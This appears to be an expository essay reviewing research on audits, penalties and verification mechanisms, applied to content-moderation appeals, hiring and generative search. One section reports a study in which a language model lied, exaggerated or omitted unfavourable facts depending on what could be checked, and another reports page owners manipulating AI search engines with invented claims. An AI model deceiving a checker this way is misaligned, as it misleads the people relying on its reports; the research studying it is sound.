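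Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, add audits to strategic classification. In the standard model, a decision maker can only give a fakeable feature less weight or drop it. In theirs, it also chooses a detection probability p for each such feature and a penalty. An agent has no reason to fake a feature if

pΔ ≥ the gain from faking,

where Δ is the difference between how an agent fares when accepted and when caught. For an appeal, Δ is 1 + F and the gain is 1, which gives the same 1/(1 + F).

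An honest alternative reduces the gain from faking. In one example, a loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6 or inflate a report of assets at a cost of 0.2. Faking saves 0.4, so with Δ = 2 the lender has to check 20% of asset reports. If the applicant had no honest way to qualify, faking would gain 0.8 and the lender would have to check 40%. Appeals against the removal of a post resemble this second case, because the user can no longer improve the post.

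Audits are also sometimes wrong. Suppose 5% of checks on honest authors wrongly find a lie, so that the author loses both the post and F. Each of the four policies in the table deters lying if its rate is slightly above the figure given.

| Share of appeals checked | Penalty F | Honest authors wrongly penalised | Loss to each | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 0.75 | 20 | 15 |
| 20% | 4 | 3 | 5 | 15 |
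| 80% | 0.25 | 12 | 1.25 | 15 |
| 100% | 4 | 15 | 5 | 75 |

The last policy does five times as much harm as the others but deters no additional people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that when audits can accuse honest people, welfare is highest with just enough auditing to deter faking.

They also find that a firm that bears none of this harm prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a social planner prefers milder penalties and more checks. The total loss is the same in the first three rows of the table, so a planner would prefer milder penalties there only if harm grew faster than the penalty. It probably does for some people, because permanently losing an account can put someone out of business, which is far worse than several short suspensions.

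Penalties deter only people with something to lose. Suppose that 100 of the 700 authors use throwaway accounts and lose nothing if caught. At a checking rate of 20%, all 100 appeal and 80 succeed. Each further percentage point of checking stops one more false restoration but requires four more checks, which cost 0.8. It also wrongly rejects another 0.15 permitted posts on average. The platform still gains 0.05, but the honest authors lose another 0.75, so the extra checking is harmful overall. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti similarly conclude that the best uniform audit often allows some faking.

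*Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification* (2020) finds that the best audit policy is simple when everyone above a threshold succeeds, as in appeals, but much harder to find when people compete for a fixed number of places, as with a shortlist. With a fixed number of places, even determining whether any audit policy can make honesty worthwhile is #P-hard, so an efficient general method is very unlikely to exist.

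### Letting the claim guide the check

A random audit does not depend on what the author wrote. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who cannot punish liars and can check only one fact, but can use the speaker's claim to decide which one.

Suppose an applicant has held two jobs, and their score in each is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. An employer wants to hire applicants whose average score is at least one half, but has time to call only one former employer. If the employer ignores what applicants say, its best rule is to call the first former employer and hire anyone who scored at least one half there. This rule is wrong 25% of the time. If the employer instead lets applicants choose which former employer it calls, and hires anyone who scored at least two thirds there, the error rate falls to about 17%, and no other rule does better.

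Sometimes a single fact is useless without a claim to compare it with. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, a lawyer says that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one. Suppose each witness independently gives one of ten equally likely accounts, so the accounts match in 10 of 100 cases. A judge who ignores the lawyer can do no better than release every suspect, which is wrong in those 10 cases. The judge can instead ask the lawyer to state both accounts and then question one witness at random. When the accounts match, the lawyer has to misstate one of them to claim a contradiction, and the judge catches this half the time. This reduces the expected number of errors to 5, while any rule without randomness makes at least 9.

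As with Glazer and Rubinstein's rules for selected evidence, the best rule here does not require commitment. But without penalties it may not be strict enough for a platform. Suppose a post is permitted only if two facts are true, and exactly one is false for each violation. Checking one fact at random would restore all 300 permitted posts and half of the 700 violations, for a payoff of 300 − 350 = −50, before the cost of checking. A penalty of just over 1 would deter all 700 authors.

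### Language models that pay for checks

A company could let a language model choose which claims to verify. *Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested this in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. One model received 12 or 24 facts, half of them checkable, and wrote a message about them. A second model could pay for a few checks before estimating every fact. The first model lost points if a check contradicted one of its claims.

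The table shows the second model's results in the version with 12 facts. The payoff is roughly accuracy minus spending, and the last column weights each fact by its importance.

| Model choosing the checks | Accuracy | Spent on checks | Payoff | True claims it disbelieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.83 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.84 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 11% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.86 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 12% |
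| Kimi K2 Thinking | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 19% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.83 | 1.03 | −0.20 | 5% |

The models were about equally accurate, so their payoffs depended mainly on how much they spent. GPT-4.1 mini spent more on checks than its estimates were worth. GPT-5 mini spent the least and had the highest payoff, but it also disbelieved more true claims than any other model, so an operator who chose by payoff alone would pick the model that was hardest on honest applicants.

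Mahmud and colleagues also varied what could be checked in messages that Grok wrote and GPT-5 mini read. When they removed all checks and made claims free, Grok lied and exaggerated much more, while GPT-5 mini became less accurate and more suspicious. When GPT-5 mini could see the truth about anything Grok disclosed, Grok largely stopped inventing facts and left out unfavourable ones instead. A platform that adds checks should therefore also state which facts an appeal must cover.

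Better instructions reduced Grok's overspending. The researchers recorded which claims the most successful model in each game had checked and how much it had spent, then gave Grok this information and a spending limit. With 24 facts, Grok spent about 19% less and its payoff rose by 6.5%. With 12 facts, its payoff rose by less than 1%.

All the applicants and sellers in these games were language models, and stronger models are now available for both roles. The same model read each message and then decided what to check, so a persuasive message could make a check less likely. A platform that relies on deterrence would do better to select appeals at random with ordinary software and use the language model only to plan the investigation.

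### Rewriting every submission

Applicants with a better writing tool can have an advantage even when nobody lies. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer rewrite every résumé with its own language model and accept an applicant if either the original or the rewrite scores high enough.

In their model, a résumé has fundamental features, such as years of experience, and style features, such as vocabulary. Rewriting a résumé with a language model is free, leaves the fundamental features unchanged, and replaces the style features with a random draw that depends only on the language model. Two groups of applicants have equally good original résumés, but one group has a better language model. Each applicant submits whichever version would score higher, and the employer cannot tell which language model an applicant used.

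Take an applicant whose original résumé would fail. If the applicant's own rewrite passes with probability p and the employer's with probability h, the chance of acceptance is

1 − (1 − p)(1 − h).

Suppose p is 0.6 in the privileged group and 0.2 in the other, and h is 0.5. The employer's rewrite raises the privileged group's chances from 60% to 80% and the other group's from 20% to 60%. This halves the gap from 40 percentage points to 20.

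The formal guarantee applies to an employer who accepts as many qualified people as possible while accepting nobody unqualified. If the same threshold achieves this with and without the extra rewrite, the scheme never lowers the acceptance rate of qualified people in either group and never widens the gap between the groups. The threshold stays the same if the employer's model is no better than the privileged group's, because the threshold already has to exclude unqualified people who use that group's model.

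Cohen and colleagues extend the scheme to n tickets by repeating the employer's rewrite. In the example, each repetition halves the gap, so three rewrites reduce it to 5 points. In the limit, the employer accepts everyone whose résumé has any chance of passing after a rewrite and rejects everyone else, regardless of group. This result requires the employer's model to be at least as good as the privileged group's, while the condition that guarantees an unchanged threshold requires it to be no better. The threshold may also stay the same when that condition isn't met, but using the same model as the privileged group satisfies both requirements.

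More tickets also make an unqualified applicant more likely to pass. If the chance of passing is 1% after each rewrite, ten independent rewrites raise it to nearly 10%. The benefits may be smaller than the theory predicts, because the model assumes each rewrite is a fresh draw, while Cohen and colleagues found that a second rewrite changed real résumés very little.

The main experiment used 520 résumés, half from project managers and half from designers. A program scored each résumé by how closely its words matched a job advertisement. The employer and a randomly chosen half of the applicants had GPT-4o, while the other applicants had a weaker model or none. The table shows the percentage of qualified applicants accepted in each group and the gap between the groups in percentage points.

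| Other group's model | Job | Accepted, one version | Accepted, two versions | Gap, one version | Gap, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Project manager | 11% | 14% | 10 | 5 |
| None | Designer | 22% | 38% | 27 | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 | Project manager | 9% | 11% | 9 | 8 |
| GPT-3.5 | Designer | 26% | 30% | 15 | 8 |
| GPT-4o mini | Project manager | 12% | 13% | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Designer | 33% | 36% | 0 | 1 |

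The scheme helped most when the other applicants had no language model, and it did little to narrow the gap when they had one nearly as good as the employer's. It still rejected most qualified applicants, because the threshold had to exclude nearly all unqualified ones. "Qualified" meant only that the person's occupation matched the job, so the experiment could not test whether the scheme finds the best designers.

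The main objection to using rewriting in moderation is that it corrects style but doesn't change the claims. It could help an honest author who writes badly, if the moderator's model prefers polished text. But all 1,000 authors could still say that they were quoting someone, and their rewritten claims would be equally fluent. If the platform had only claims that any author could make just as easily, its best payoff would still be 0.

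### Rewarding claims the reader can check

Penalties discourage misleading content but do not reward useful information. *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine* (Xu, Guo and Xiong, 2026) studies this problem in search engines that write an answer and cite web pages. Page owners rewrite their pages to attract citations. In a five-round simulation, the pages accumulated unsupported claims even though the engine had been warned about such rewriting in its instructions.

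Xu and colleagues explain why a platform may not want to penalise suspicious style heavily. Good pages often share features with manipulative ones, such as clear headings and confident summaries. The more they overlap, the more a penalty hurts good pages, and when the overlap is large enough, the platform does best with no penalty at all.

Their mechanism adds a reward. A language model compares the rewritten page with the earlier version and counts the facts, figures and named sources that the earlier version supports and the new one makes more prominent. Each page then gets the score

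suspicion − λ × min(maximum credit, credit per claim × number of supported claims),

where λ is the strength of the reward. Suspicion depends on how much the owner changed the page and how closely the changes match known manipulative patterns. The engine receives the pages with the lowest scores first, but the platform removes none of them. For example, a page about earphones gets credit for bringing forward their battery life, weight and sweat resistance, but none for adding that they are "industry-leading".

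The table compares the mechanism with three other defences on shopping questions, using Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The first column of figures shows how much each defence reduced the rewritten pages' visibility. The second compares the pages' final visibility with their visibility before rewriting.

| Defence | Visibility removed | Change from original visibility | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning the engine | 2.7% | −2.0% | 0.7 |
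| Removing suspicious pages | 50.2% | −50.8% | −0.6 |
| Deleting suspicious phrases | −1.0% | 0.0% | −1.0 |
| Rewarding supported claims | 14.4% | +2.2% | 16.6 |

Across three sets of questions and three engines, the mechanism's sum beat the best alternative by an average of 12.1 points. But the sum is a poor measure of success. Let g₀ be a page's original visibility, gₐ its visibility after rewriting with no defence, and g_d its visibility with the defence. The sum is then

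(gₐ − g_d)/gₐ + (g_d − g₀)/g₀ = g_d(1/g₀ − 1/gₐ).

A weaker defence therefore produces a higher sum for any rewrite that gains visibility. The figures in the last row imply that the rewrites would have gained about 19% without a defence, which would have scored 19 instead of 17. The other defences were tested on rewrites that gained 1% at most, so their sums stayed close to zero.

The mechanism reduced the gain from rewriting pages from about 19% to 2% without pushing them below their original visibility. A language model rated the quality of the rewritten pages at 0.760, compared with 0.724 to 0.741 under the other defences. The answers improved less, scoring 0.520 compared with 0.506 to 0.515. These ratings suggest a small benefit to readers.

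In further tests without the suspicion penalty, page owners collected the reward while continuing to manipulate. When attackers could create a second page to support their invented claims, and the platform checked claims against that page, many of the inventions escaped detection. Telling page owners the rule weakened the mechanism, but it still worked better than a warning.

The platform therefore needs a record that the author cannot rewrite. For an appeal, that could be the copy of the thread saved when the platform removed the post. Authors would then do best to point to relevant messages instead of describing their good character. The earlier version of a web page is a weaker standard, because its claims may have been false from the start. A new page has no earlier version, so it gets no reward.

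### Paying advisers without letting them grade themselves

People who report posts or who review appeals may also mislead a platform, especially if it pays them for being right. Suppose a language model reads a flagger's note and decides whether the post is a violation, and the platform pays the flagger a bonus if the model agrees with the flag. The flagger then earns the bonus by persuading the model, whether or not the note is accurate.

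*Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes *settlement factorization* for such cases. The adviser's report may influence the decision, but the label that determines the adviser's pay has to come from a source the report does not influence. A platform could use the flagger's note when deciding about the post, then pay the flagger according to the verdict of a separate reviewer who never sees the note or a summary of it.

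In practice, some influence may remain. Honest advice is still the adviser's best choice if

margin > D + 2Lε.

- The *margin* is how much more an honest report earns than the best misleading one when the label is free of influence.
- D is the most an adviser could gain outside the payment by changing the decision.
- L is how far the payment can vary with the label.
- ε, the *leakage*, is the largest difference in the probability of any result between the label in use and an uninfluenced one.

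The factor of 2 arises because leakage can lower an honest adviser's expected reward and raise a dishonest one's. Suppose the fair label for a post would be "violation" half the time, but the reviewer's bias raises that probability to ½ + ε. A flagger who earns 1 for matching the label then expects ½ + ε for saying "violation" and ½ − ε for saying "permitted", a difference of 2ε.

With a margin of 0.10, D = 0.02 and L = 1, an ε of 0.03 makes the right-hand side 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. This is below the margin, so honesty is the adviser's best strategy. If ε is 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.02 + 0.10 = 0.12, which exceeds the margin, and the guarantee fails. Some advisers might still be honest, but Della Penna proves that no smaller allowance for leakage would be safe in every case.

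Larger payments can outweigh an adviser's outside interest in the decision, but they cannot compensate for too much leakage. Doubling the payments doubles the margin and the leakage term L but does not change D. With ε at 0.03, this raises the surplus from 0.02 to 0.06. With ε at 0.05, the margin and L both double to 0.20 and still cancel, so no payment is large enough to cover D.

Random audits can also help. If the platform pays according to an uninfluenced label in a share p of cases, leakage falls to (1 − p)ε. In the example with ε at 0.05, leakage has to fall below 0.04, so the platform must audit more than 20% of cases. The flagger must not be able to affect which cases the platform audits, or they could mislead it where an audit was unlikely.

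The source of the label affects the incentive to be honest even when nobody can manipulate the label. Suppose 11 reviewers each judge correctly 80% of the time, and the majority decides. If their pay depends only on whether the group's decision is right, one reviewer's verdict affects their pay only when the other ten split evenly. By Della Penna's formula, honesty then earns at most 0.026 more than dishonesty when the highest and lowest possible payments differ by 1. Paying each reviewer for agreeing with the majority of the other ten raises this figure to 0.58.

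The design suits paid reviewers and flaggers whose interest in any one post is small. An author who appeals gains 1 from restoration, so D is 1. With the other figures unchanged and ε at 0.03, the platform would have to multiply its payments by more than 25, so an author could gain or lose more than 25 times the value of the post. The platform would also need a label for the author's intention that did not depend on what the author said, and if it had such a label, it could use it to decide the appeal.

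Nobody has yet tested settlement factorization experimentally. Della Penna acknowledges that it does not prevent collusion or stop one person from operating several accounts, and the separate evaluator may be wrong. Running the same language model twice with different prompts does not guarantee independence, since both runs may share biases.

### Who loses, and what it costs to ignore arguments

A platform could avoid all these difficulties by reading only the post. In the appeals example, it would then restore nothing, get a payoff of 0, and wrongly reject all 300 honest authors. Audits with a 5% error rate would restore 297 of their posts for a payoff of 297 − 12 = 285, so the platform would lose 285 by ignoring arguments. If nobody could establish the authors' intentions, ignoring arguments would not lower its payoff, because claims that any author could make just as easily could not improve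 its decisions.

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that the welfare gain from auditing cannot exceed the value of the information in the features that applicants can fake. Dropping such a feature instead of auditing it hurts the honest applicants whom the feature would have helped. In hiring, these might include people with an unexplained gap in employment or an unusual career.

Among honest people, audits hurt those with valuable accounts most. At a checking rate of 20% and an error rate of 5%, an honest author has a 1% chance of a wrongful penalty. Someone who earns a living from the account might value it as much as 100 posts. The expected loss from appealing is 1.01 posts, slightly more than restoration is worth, so this author doesn't appeal, while someone with less at stake does.

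Rewriting removes the advantage of applicants who write well or pay for a better tool. An employer that values writing also loses information, since a weak writer's résumé may pass because the employer's rewrite improved it. Rewards for checkable claims don't help people whose good reasons left no record, such as an author who condemned an insult in an offline conversation. Under settlement factorization, a careful flagger loses pay whenever the separate reviewer makes a mistake, and the platform must pay for a second judgement.

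Ignoring appeals does not stop people from arguing, because they can put the argument in the post itself. Experienced rule-breakers would learn to add a sentence condemning the insult they are posting, but someone who quotes an insult once and assumes that friends will understand would not think to add one.
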